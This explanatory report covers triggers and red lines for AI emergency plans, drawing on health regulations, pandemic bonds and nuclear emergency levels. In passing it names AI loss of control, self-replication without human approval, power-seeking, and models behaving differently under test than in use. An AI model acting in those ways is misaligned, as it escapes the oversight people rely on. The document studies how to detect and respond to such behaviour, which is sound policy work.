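# Red lines and triggers for AI emergency response plans

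## What are a red line and a trigger in an emergency plan?

An emergency response plan is a set of actions, powers and roles that takes effect only when someone activates it. Hospitals keep such plans for mass casualties, and cities keep them for floods. Plans for AI are newer and fewer. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report left out AI, and they urged officials to write plans for specific AI scenarios.

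Most of this planning concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legal definitions vary. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a closely related term, "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, or weights) that work across many contexts and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

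An emergency plan needs a trigger, which is an observable condition that sets off a named action by a named body. Writers on AI also use the term "red line" for a limit that governments or developers declare nobody must cross. People often use the two terms interchangeably, even though a trigger starts a response rather than prohibiting something.

### Forbidding and activating

Some forbidden acts are not emergencies. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, which means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them worse for a low score. A 2025 guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, counts this ban among the red lines already in force, and defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain uses and behaviours of AI. An organisation that scored people this way would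 break the law and face a penalty, but nobody would need to convene a crisis committee, because investigation and punishment can take months without making matters much worse.

An emergency can also arise when nobody has broken a rule. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a developer tests a powerful model, finds that it could help people make biological weapons, and adds safeguards. Some of its scientists warn that they cannot rule out a way around the safeguards, but the executives side with less worried scientists and publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. Within a few months, someone discovers a cheap technique that defeats the safeguards. The release was legal, since the paper mentions a ban on such releases only as something the government might introduce, and nobody has yet built a weapon when the technique is discovered. The government still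 has an emergency because it cannot recall the weights, but a plan that required a broken rule would not be activated.

The literature uses the two terms inconsistently. Wasil and colleagues write in one recommendation of "red-lines" or "triggers" that determine when a plan comes into force, and in another, about diplomacy, of red lines as prohibited capabilities or uses. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), red lines are thresholds at which developers or governments launch a large response, which makes them triggers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched at the United Nations in September 2025, uses the term to mean prohibitions. The inconsistency matters because a government may announce a prohibition and assume it has also planned what to do if someone breaks it.

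Planners can also deliberately link a red line to a trigger. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, proposes that states agree on crisis-specific red lines in advance and that a breach should activate set protocols, such as threat reporting when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. It also recommends domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under pre-defined trigger conditions. These would let a government demand data quickly, restrict operations temporarily and open international crisis channels, all subject to judicial limits. Chatham House argues that officials in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which American officials had a full draft ready years before it was politically possible. It concedes that using any such draft still depends on political will at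 the time.

If the trigger is the red line itself, the response starts only after the forbidden thing has happened. Triggers can instead be set below the limit, as in pollution control. EPA Victoria's *Preparing a risk management and monitoring program* (2026), guidance from the environmental regulator of an Australian state, gives the example of a treatment plant whose discharge should contain no more than 0.01 milligrams of arsenic per litre. The plant can set triggers at 75%, 85% and 95% of that level. Staff might repeat the test at the first trigger, sample more often or reduce the discharge at the second, and shut the process down at the third.

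It is not obvious how to copy this for AI. A percentage of a limit can only be calculated if the limit is a number, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing AI threshold definitions as largely qualitative, capability-based or both.

### What a red line needs

In *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article from March 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on AI say that a red line should have three properties. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation would do severe harm and plainly violate social norms. Universality means that the line holds across contexts, countries and times.

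They then list nine candidates and admit that several fall short. Defamation has grey areas, and defamation law differs between countries, as do the categories that discrimination law protects. Advice about weapons of mass destruction is one of the gravest dangers on the list, but a ban on it has trouble with the first property. The ban is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge.

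For such cases, the OECD.AI article suggests that policymakers draw one boundary around what is definitely acceptable and another around what is definitely not, then narrow the grey area between them by working through examples. This method works better for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human approval, because that involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is harder to separate from acceptable behaviour, because a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task for its user is, in a sense, increasing its power.

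Precise thresholds also have a drawback, which several researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* raised and the study calls a specification problem. A threshold tied to something exact, such as a score on a particular test, corresponds less closely to the danger that prompted it.

Like a red line, a trigger must be clear, but it need not involve wrongdoing, and it should not be the same everywhere. A hurricane forecast sets off evacuation orders even though nobody has done anything wrong. *Indicators and Triggers* (2013), a planning guide from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, describes a 2011 storm system that produced tornadoes in both Joplin, Missouri, and Minneapolis. Joplin began its disaster response immediately. In Minneapolis, no hospital or ambulance service activated its disaster plan, because early reports indicated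 mostly minor injuries that normal operations could handle. By the same reasoning, a country with a small cybersecurity agency might sensibly activate an AI emergency plan sooner than a country with a large one.

### The six parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what someone observes, the threshold, the evidence required, who decides and by when, the action that follows, and how the response ends. A threshold is only a level on a scale, and the Institute of Medicine notes that not every threshold has a trigger attached. It advises planners to choose the response first, then the indicators and trigger points that would justify it.

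A household smoke alarm that calls the fire brigade has all six parts. Scarpelli (2017), in *Fire alarm signal verification*, gives the rules for company-monitored alarms in Vancouver, Washington, where she was fire marshal. The table compares such an alarm with EPA Victoria's worked example of a factory that discharges treated water into a creek.

| Part | Smoke alarm in a monitored house | Factory discharging into a creek |
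|---|---|---|
| What someone observes | Smoke in the air | Acidity (pH) of the water |
| Threshold | A preset level of smoke | Below pH 6 for an alert; below pH 5 for a breach of the licence |
| Evidence required | A phone call to the house to confirm the fire | A reading from a backup sensor |
| Who decides, and by when | Staff of the monitoring company, within 90 seconds | The site's environmental officer, who alerts the quality officer within 24 hours |
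| Action | The company notifies the dispatch centre, which sends the fire brigade | Daily monitoring; below pH 5, immediate chemical dosing |
| End | The officer at the scene declares the house safe | The water returns to pH 6 or above |

A smoke alarm detects smoke as a stand-in for fire, but cooking also makes smoke. UL (2014), the American product-safety organisation, describes two common designs. One registers how smoke scatters or blocks a beam of light, and the other registers how smoke disturbs the charged particles in a small chamber. Cleary (2016), in *A Study on the Performance of Current Smoke Alarms*, measured 45 models for the US standards institute and found that their sensitivities spanned nearly the whole range the rules allow. A new standard required alarms to respond to burning and smouldering foam but stay silent while someone broiled hamburgers, and he judged that probably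 none of the 45 would pass. Even for this cheap and familiar device, engineers had not settled where to set the threshold.

Under these rules, anyone in the house can confirm a fire, but only people on a pre-assigned list can cancel the alarm. If nobody answers the phone, or the answer is unclear, the company must notify the dispatch centre at once. If the signal shows that water is flowing through a sprinkler system, the company skips the phone call. Scarpelli wanted fewer false alarms, and the rules aim to reduce them without delaying the fire brigade when nobody answers.

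An AI plan needs a similar rule for when nobody answers, perhaps more urgently. Chatham House observes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. If an official calls a company to ask whether an incident is real, the company's staff may be the only people who know, and they may have reasons not to answer.

Triggers differ in how much judgment they require. The Institute of Medicine calls a trigger scripted if frontline staff can act on it immediately. For example, they might start the mass-casualty plan when an incident has more than 20 victims. A non-scripted trigger, such as the declaration of an influenza pandemic, requires experts to interpret uncertain data, so planners must settle in advance who receives the briefing, who does the analysis and who makes the decision. Scripted triggers are quick to act on, but they can send too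 many or too few resources to an incident.

The plan should also set a condition for ending the response. Without one, emergency restrictions stay in place until someone has the authority and the will to lift them.

### What a trigger can rest on

A trigger can be based on what a system can do, what has happened, or an estimate of how likely harm is. Fire safety uses all three. A limit on how much petrol a garage may hold is based on what could burn, a smoke alarm responds to something already burning, and a fire-danger warning on a hot, windy day is based on a forecast of how likely fire is.

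For AI, one kind of limit is a capability threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined it in its safety framework as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that signals more risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this definition and several examples, including a model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Evidence that a system has reached a threshold comes from evaluations, which are tests of what the system can do or tends to do. Evaluators might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. A capability threshold can allow a long lead time, which is the interval between the trigger and the harm it is meant to prevent, but it can also set off a costly response to a system that would never have hurt anyone.

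An event trigger responds to something that has happened, such as a break-in or a death. The facts are usually easier to establish, and sometimes one fact is enough. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a single case of anthrax. But harm may already be under way. Near misses, incidents that could have caused severe harm but did not, are valuable because they provide evidence before the damage occurs.

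Estimates of likelihood are common where forecasters have a track record. In one of the Institute of Medicine's examples, a forecast that a Category 4 hurricane will make landfall in 96 hours triggers evacuation orders. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes against a series of past cases, as meteorologists can with hurricanes.

The choice of basis can decide whether a plan works. In the earlier example of the published model whose safeguards were broken, the developer's own tests had revealed the dangerous capability before release, so a capability threshold could have started a response while the weights were still private. An estimate of risk could have done the same if anyone had turned the scientists' doubts into one. An event trigger set on the discovery of the bypass would have worked as designed, but only after the weights were public.

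### The missing thresholds for loss of control

The gap is clearest for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A study from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines the term more broadly, as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. In July 2025 the study reported that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start an emergency response.

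Somani and colleagues also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. The evidence was weak because detection relied on evaluations before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators, and a model may behave differently under test than in use. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds the term "loss of control" in a California statute and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but finds no shared understanding of it that policymakers could act on.

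The problem persisted a year later, and it extends beyond loss of control. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three simulations with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no clear trigger for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They named pre-agreed thresholds as a priority. They also had no independent way to assess the model and depended on its developer's account of the risk, so they would have had to ask the developer whether a threshold based on the model's capabilities had been crossed.

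## How do health authorities decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

The International Health Regulations (2005), in force since June 2007, give health officials a written procedure for deciding when an incident becomes an emergency. They bind 196 countries and divide the decision into two steps. A government first decides whether an event on its territory is worrying enough to report to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", or international emergency for short.

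The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), a resolution of WHO's member states, gives the current definition. An international emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so somebody has to judge whether an outbreak fits it.

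### Which outbreaks a government must report

Each country designates a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) describes these offices as critical to making the Regulations work, because they share information about outbreaks with WHO. Officials decide what to report using a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, the *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*.

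The flowchart names four diseases that a country must always report, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the severe lung disease that spread from China in 2003. Staff need no further judgement once a laboratory has confirmed the case, so this is what the Institute of Medicine calls a scripted trigger (and a model for some proposed AI criteria). A second list covers diseases such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. Some countries see these regularly, so a case does not automatically require a report, but officials must always assess it. They must also assess any other event that could matter abroad, including illness of unknown cause. COVID-19 was on neither list in December 2019, so the system could cover it only through this last category.

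For everything outside the first list, officials answer four questions, which WHO's *Reporting events* sets out:

- Does the event do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Does it pose a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. A bad malaria season may kill many people but still get only one yes in a country that has such a season every year. Unlike the others, the fourth question concerns how foreign governments might react, whether or not the disease justifies their reaction.

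Countries have 48 hours to assess an event once officials learn of it, and 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. An outbreak can therefore spread undetected for weeks without anyone missing a deadline. WHO can partly make up for this by picking up reports from other sources, such as the press, and asking the government to confirm them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

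### The 2026 Ebola outbreak and the four questions

In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported an Ebola outbreak in the north-eastern province of Ituri. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. WHO's statement of 17 May, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and one later news report give enough facts to work through Annex 2.

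| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri; at least four deaths among health workers; no approved vaccine or treatment | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Unusual clusters of deaths across several health zones, from a rare virus | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, in travellers from Congo with no apparent link to each other | Yes |
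| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | By 20 May the United States had banned entry by citizens of Congo, Uganda and Sudan | Yes |

Congo would have had to notify WHO on the first two answers alone, even if nobody had carried the virus to Uganda.

The harder problem was that for weeks nobody had the facts needed to use the flowchart. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a WHO specialist thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in the region, and health workers were fleeing the fighting. The standard test was designed for the more common Zaire strain and missed this strain, and the only laboratory in the country able to identify it was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away.

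The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, complained that WHO had been "a little late". Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, replied that WHO supports countries' own work and does not replace it. Both can be true. A more sensitive threshold in Annex 2 would not have helped here, because the tests were negative and officials had no sign of Ebola to assess. A test that could detect the virus might have saved weeks.

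### How consistently officials apply Annex 2

The words "serious", "unusual" and "significant" leave room for disagreement. In 2009 researchers from Geneva, some of them WHO staff, measured that disagreement by asking the focal points of 193 countries to apply Annex 2 to ten fictional events and say whether each required notification. About three quarters took part. A panel of experts assessed the same events independently.

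The panel thought that five of the ten events required notification. A median of 82% of focal points agreed with the panel on those five, and agreement on each event was at least 76%. On the other five, median agreement was 51%, with a range of 42% to 60%, so about half of the focal points would have reported an event that the panel thought did not require notification.

This is a reasonable balance for a first-stage trigger. The Regulations ask countries to report every event that *may* be an international emergency, and an unnecessary report takes up some WHO staff time, while a missed one could do far more harm. The researchers still recommended clearer definitions and more specific criteria.

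The result probably overstates how well the system works in practice. Focal points were given written descriptions of invented events, with the facts already gathered, and they risked nothing by answering yes. A real notification can lead to cancelled flights and lost exports. The study measured whether officials understand the rule in much the same way, which is easier to achieve than getting governments to follow it when doing so is expensive.

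### The Director-General's decision

When WHO learns of an event, its Director-General consults the government concerned. If both consider it an international emergency, the Director-General can declare one and then ask an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, what countries should do. If the Director-General and the government cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General must also ask the committee whether the event qualifies. The Director-General makes the final decision and is not bound by the committee's advice.

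In practice, every Director-General had waited for the committee to meet before declaring an emergency. On 17 May 2026, Tedros became the first to declare one before convening it, as he told reporters (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Congo when the WHO Director-General declared the emergency. In his statement, he treated the gaps in the data as a reason for concern. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other, which suggested that many infections had gone undetected. By 20 May, Congo had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones, so a trigger of 100 confirmed cases would still not have been met.

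On 22 May, WHO issued the temporary recommendations listed in its *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It asked Congo and Uganda to activate national emergency centres, follow every contact of a patient for 21 days and screen travellers leaving the country. It asked neighbouring states to investigate any suspected case within 24 hours, and advised all other countries against suspending flights or refusing entry. The Regulations define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice, so a government that disagrees can ignore them, as the American entry ban shows.

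Other bodies take their own actions when an emergency is declared. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), began the countdown for the "100 Days Mission", an effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency. The 100 days ended in August. The first two vaccines made for the Bundibugyo virus were not due to enter mid-stage trials until late November, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*.

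The Regulations also cover how an emergency ends. Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, so the committee has to review the evidence again. It did so for Ebola in August and November 2026, and Tedros kept the emergency in force both times. He ended the previous emergency, for mpox, on 5 September 2025, about a year after declaring it. WHO declared no new international emergency in 2025.

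A prompt declaration did not contain the outbreak. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that Congo had recorded more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. Infections and deaths were rising about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. Daily Sabah describes attacks on health workers, some of whom had reportedly gone unpaid since August. Donors had pledged about $2.9 billion but paid out less than half of it. Nobody knows how much worse a later declaration would have made the outbreak, but declaring an emergency could not make donors pay or stop the fighting.

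### Influenza in 2009: a trigger that measured the wrong thing

WHO declared its first international emergency on 25 April 2009, over a new H1N1 influenza virus. At the time it also used a separate six-phase scale for influenza. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant that a country in another region also had a sustained outbreak. WHO moved to Phase 5 on 29 April and to Phase 6 on 11 June.

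The virus met the definition of Phase 6, but on the day WHO announced Phase 6, its Director-General, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity. The phases depended only on where a virus was spreading, so a mild virus could reach Phase 6 if it spread widely enough.

This mattered because several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat to benefit drug companies. A committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg completed the official review in 2011. It found no evidence of that, but criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases and advised governments to base their actions on their own assessments of risk.

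The trigger worked as designed, but planners had mistakenly tied expensive actions to how widely the disease had spread, when those actions made sense only for a severe disease. They could have avoided this by choosing the actions first and then asking what evidence would justify them, as the Institute of Medicine advises.

### Ebola in 2014: a trigger that nobody wanted to pull

WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. Liberia confirmed its first cases a week later, so the disease had crossed a border. On 21 June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared an international emergency on 8 August, four and a half months after the first announcement. By then, the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed more than 11,000.

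Internal messages that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO staff were discussing a declaration in early June, so the delay did not come from a lack of information. The staff worried that a declaration might anger the governments involved, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, reviewed WHO's performance in 2015 and found the delay unjustifiable.

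The definition of an international emergency includes none of those worries, but a declaration harms the country concerned, and whoever makes it is blamed for that harm. Waiting did more harm, but that harm was less certain in June and fell on people who had no part in the discussion. A trigger that depends on one person's judgement will tend to be late when that person is blamed more directly for false alarms than for misses.

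During the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in Congo, WHO's Emergency Committee declined three times to recommend declaring an international emergency. In April 2019 its chair said a declaration would bring no added benefit, but the International Health Regulations do not list added benefit as a criterion. WHO declared an emergency on 17 July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began.

### COVID-19 in January 2020: a trigger with only two positions

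The Emergency Committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. According to WHO's account of the meeting, several members thought a declaration was premature because of its "restrictive and binary nature". Tedros waited until the committee met again on 30 January and supported a declaration, which he made the same day. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases had grown from under 600 to more than 7,700.

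Some members evidently believed that the outbreak deserved some kind of warning, but the only one available was the highest. A graded scale might have let them agree immediately on a lower level.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which former heads of government Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark led for WHO, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared the emergency on 22 January, about a week before he did. It is unclear whether that would have made much difference. The panel more harshly criticized most governments for waiting throughout February to see what would happen, even though WHO had already issued the highest alert in international law. Many acted forcefully only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations.

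### The higher tier

In June 2024, member states adopted amendments that created a legal category called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments came into force for most countries on 19 September 2025. The United States had rejected them in July 2025.

A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions, all of them at once:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
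- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems to respond, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The definition corrects part of the mistake of 2009, because a mild virus that spread everywhere would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The phrase "at high risk" allows the Director-General to act on a forecast, before hospitals are full. Like the older definition, this one sets no numerical thresholds.

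The new tier only partly addresses the complaint about a binary alarm, because it sits above the existing level. In 2015, Stocking's panel asked for an intermediate level below a full emergency, so that WHO could raise concern earlier. Drafts of the 2024 amendments included an "early action alert" of this kind, but negotiators dropped it. A committee as divided as the one of January 2020 would still have to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing. The higher tier would help in the weeks after that decision, by letting WHO formally tell governments that the situation had worsened.

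To be effective, a WHO declaration of a pandemic emergency has to trigger action. The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty text that WHO's members adopted in May 2025, sets out one such action. Participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. The scheme depends on a further annex and on contracts with the manufacturers.

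The Ebola epidemic of 2026 was the first international emergency to which the new tier could apply. Tedros decided in May that the epidemic did not qualify, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) repeated that judgement in August, even though WHO called the epidemic's rapid growth in Congo a matter of grave concern. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July. Under the first condition, an epidemic that is devastating one country qualifies only if it is likely to spread widely in others. This condition follows from the tier's purpose of mobilising the whole world, but it also means that the number of deaths alone can never activate the tier.

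### Pandemic bonds: a trigger without a decision-maker

The World Bank instead relied on published conditions, with no committee involved in the decision. In 2017 it sold $320 million of "pandemic bonds" to investors and added about $105 million of similar cover through other contracts. Donor governments helped pay the investors a high rate of interest. In return, the investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions, and the Bank would pass that money to poor countries to fight the disease. A private risk-modelling firm compared WHO's case and death counts with the conditions and announced the result.

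For Ebola, the main conditions were as follows:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak;
- at least 250 people had died;
- at least 20 people had died in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing.

The Congolese epidemic of 2018–2020 far exceeded the threshold in the second condition, with 2,299 deaths by Daily Sabah's count. But it failed the third because only a few people died across the border in Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. The Bank sent more than $50 million from a separate cash fund, which its managers could spend at their discretion.

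COVID-19 spread to enough countries early on, but the 12-week wait lasted until late March 2020, and the modelling firm then had to establish that cases were growing fast enough in poor countries. On 17 April, 11 weeks after WHO's declaration and with more than two million cases confirmed worldwide, the firm reported that the outbreak had met every condition by 31 March. The bonds and related contracts paid about $196 million, which the Bank divided among 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each.

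Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in 2019 that the scheme was bound to fail. Money is most useful at the start of an outbreak, and these conditions delayed it until many people had died. The Bank replied that the bonds were meant for large epidemics in several countries and that other funds covered the early stages. It later abandoned plans for a second bond issue.

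One strength of the mechanical design was that governments could not lobby to change a death count, and no official had to take the blame for acting on it. When the Bank announced the scheme in 2016, it estimated that such a fund could have released $100 million for West Africa as early as July 2014. WHO's leaders, who were free to use their judgement, did not declare an emergency until August. Much of the slowness that Jonas criticised came from this scheme's conditions, which had to make payouts rare enough for investors to accept the risk. A mechanical trigger with lower thresholds would have paid out sooner and more often, but the scheme would have cost more to fund.

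In May 2026, a fixed rule would have missed relevant evidence, however low its thresholds. On 17 May there were eight confirmed cases in Congo and one confirmed death abroad, and a payout under the bonds' conditions would have been at least several weeks away. Tedros could take into account the positive samples, the unconnected patients in Kampala and the deaths among health workers, each of which the designers of a formula would have had to think of in advance.

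## How do nuclear plants and nuclear inspectors set their triggers?

American nuclear plants use both a formula, as the World Bank did, and one person's judgement, as WHO does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires each one to keep a list of emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines these as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers" that place the plant in one of four emergency classes. The class determines what the plant's staff and the local authorities do.

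Operators usually adapt their lists from NEI 99-01, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. The sixth revision is *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012). The institute published a seventh in September 2024, and the NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2025) endorsed that revision a year later.

### Four classes and their deadlines

The table shortens the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification* and adds radiation doses from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024). These are doses that a person at or beyond the edge of the site could receive.

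| Class | Condition of the plant | Dose that triggers it | What the declaration sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could decline | None | Staff get ready and start handling the event systematically |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | 10 millirem | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities receive current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed, or probably will | 100 millirem | Monitoring teams go out; people who would run an evacuation take up their posts |
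| General Emergency | The core has suffered substantial damage, or soon will, and radioactive material could escape | 1,000 millirem | Authorities begin protective actions that they planned in advance |

The highest threshold, 1,000 millirem (10 millisieverts), is the lowest dose at which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends evacuating or sheltering people. The other two are set at a tenth and a hundredth of that dose, much as the arsenic triggers in Victoria are set at fractions of a limit.

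Engineers calculate the trigger backwards from a dose, because no gauge can show the dose that somebody at the fence is going to receive. They assume a mix of radioactive substances and weather conditions, then work out what a monitor at the plant would read during a release that would cause a dose of, say, 100 millirem. That reading becomes the trigger. Because it is only an approximation, staff following the guide switch to a calculation based on the actual weather and the actual state of the plant once they have one.

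Operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of getting information that shows a threshold has been crossed. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, and must notify the NRC immediately afterwards, at most an hour after the declaration. Some thresholds include a duration, such as a high reading that lasts 15 minutes. The emergency director, who is in charge, should declare the emergency without waiting if the reading will clearly last that long, or if the plant is about to cross a threshold.

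As under the International Health Regulations, the time limit starts only when officials have the information. If a trigger depends on a laboratory analysis, the 15 minutes begin when the results arrive. The seventh revision removed one such trigger, for radioactive water leaving the site, because collecting and analysing a sample could take several hours. It also removed a trigger for releasing twice the permitted amount of radioactivity for an hour. The Nuclear Energy Institute reasoned that the plant's ordinary staff could deal with such a release without activating the emergency plan.

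Plants use the lower emergency classes regularly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counts 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious. Using the lower classes gives staff practice with real events. It also lets a worried operator declare a low-level emergency, an option WHO's committee did not have in January 2020.

### Three barriers

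The most important triggers concern the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The first is the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second is the reactor coolant system, meaning the reactor vessel and the pipes that carry water through it. The third is the containment, a strong sealed building around both.

For each barrier, the guide lists signs that it is lost and signs that it is potentially lost. Operators then apply three rules:

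- a loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system is an Alert;
- a loss or potential loss of any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency;
- a loss of any two barriers, with a loss or potential loss of the third, is a General Emergency.

Suppose a pipe in a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, springs a leak that operators cannot shut off. The table follows the accident using the thresholds in the sixth revision. The temperatures come from sensors just above the core.

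| What operators see | State of the barriers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The leak exceeds 25 gallons (95 litres) a minute | All three hold | Unusual Event |
| The usual pump cannot replace the lost water, so operators start a standby pump | Coolant system potentially lost | Alert |
| The leak grows until the reactor needs its emergency cooling system | Coolant system lost | Alert |
| Emergency cooling falters and the sensors pass 700°F (371°C) | Coolant system lost, cladding potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
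| The sensors pass 1,200°F (649°C) | Coolant system and cladding lost | Site Area Emergency |
| Operators try to restore cooling for 15 minutes without success | Coolant system and cladding lost, containment potentially lost | General Emergency |

In the last row, the containment may be intact, with no dangerous release outside. The Nuclear Energy Institute explains that nobody can reliably predict how long a containment will hold once the core is badly damaged, so an intact containment doesn't justify waiting. Declaring early gives officials more time to move people. A radiation monitor inside the containment can also trigger a General Emergency if it reaches the level engineers would expect with a fifth of the cladding failed. An NRC study had found that it takes about that much damage to cause a release large enough to require protecting the public.

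The rules also guard against overreaction, because evacuations can hurt people. Two separate problems that each justify an Alert still justify only an Alert together. Potential losses of three barriers justify a Site Area Emergency, because a General Emergency requires two barriers to have actually failed.

Each column of the barrier table ends with a judgement clause that lets the emergency director treat a barrier as lost or potentially lost because of any condition that, in the director's opinion, indicates it. Each of the four emergency classes has a similar clause. The pandemic bonds had no such clauses. The clauses mostly widen the director's power to declare an emergency. A director may declare one that no reading requires, but may not ignore a confirmed reading because a declaration would be embarrassing or expensive. In 2014, WHO's leaders were free to hold off declaring for those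 reasons.

Like crews who watch for missile attacks, staff have to confirm that a reading is real, for instance by checking a second instrument. The guide therefore tells operators to keep thresholds within the range in which an instrument is accurate, and never to use "off-scale high" as a threshold, because a broken gauge can give the same reading.

Losing an instrument can be part of a trigger. Operators of a shut-down reactor must declare a Site Area Emergency if they cannot read its water level for 30 minutes and other signs suggest that the fuel is uncovered.

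Under the sixth revision, operators can lower or end an Alert once its cause has gone. They end a General Emergency without stepping it down through the lower classes, and then begin a recovery phase.

### Three Mile Island: the reading that nobody could see

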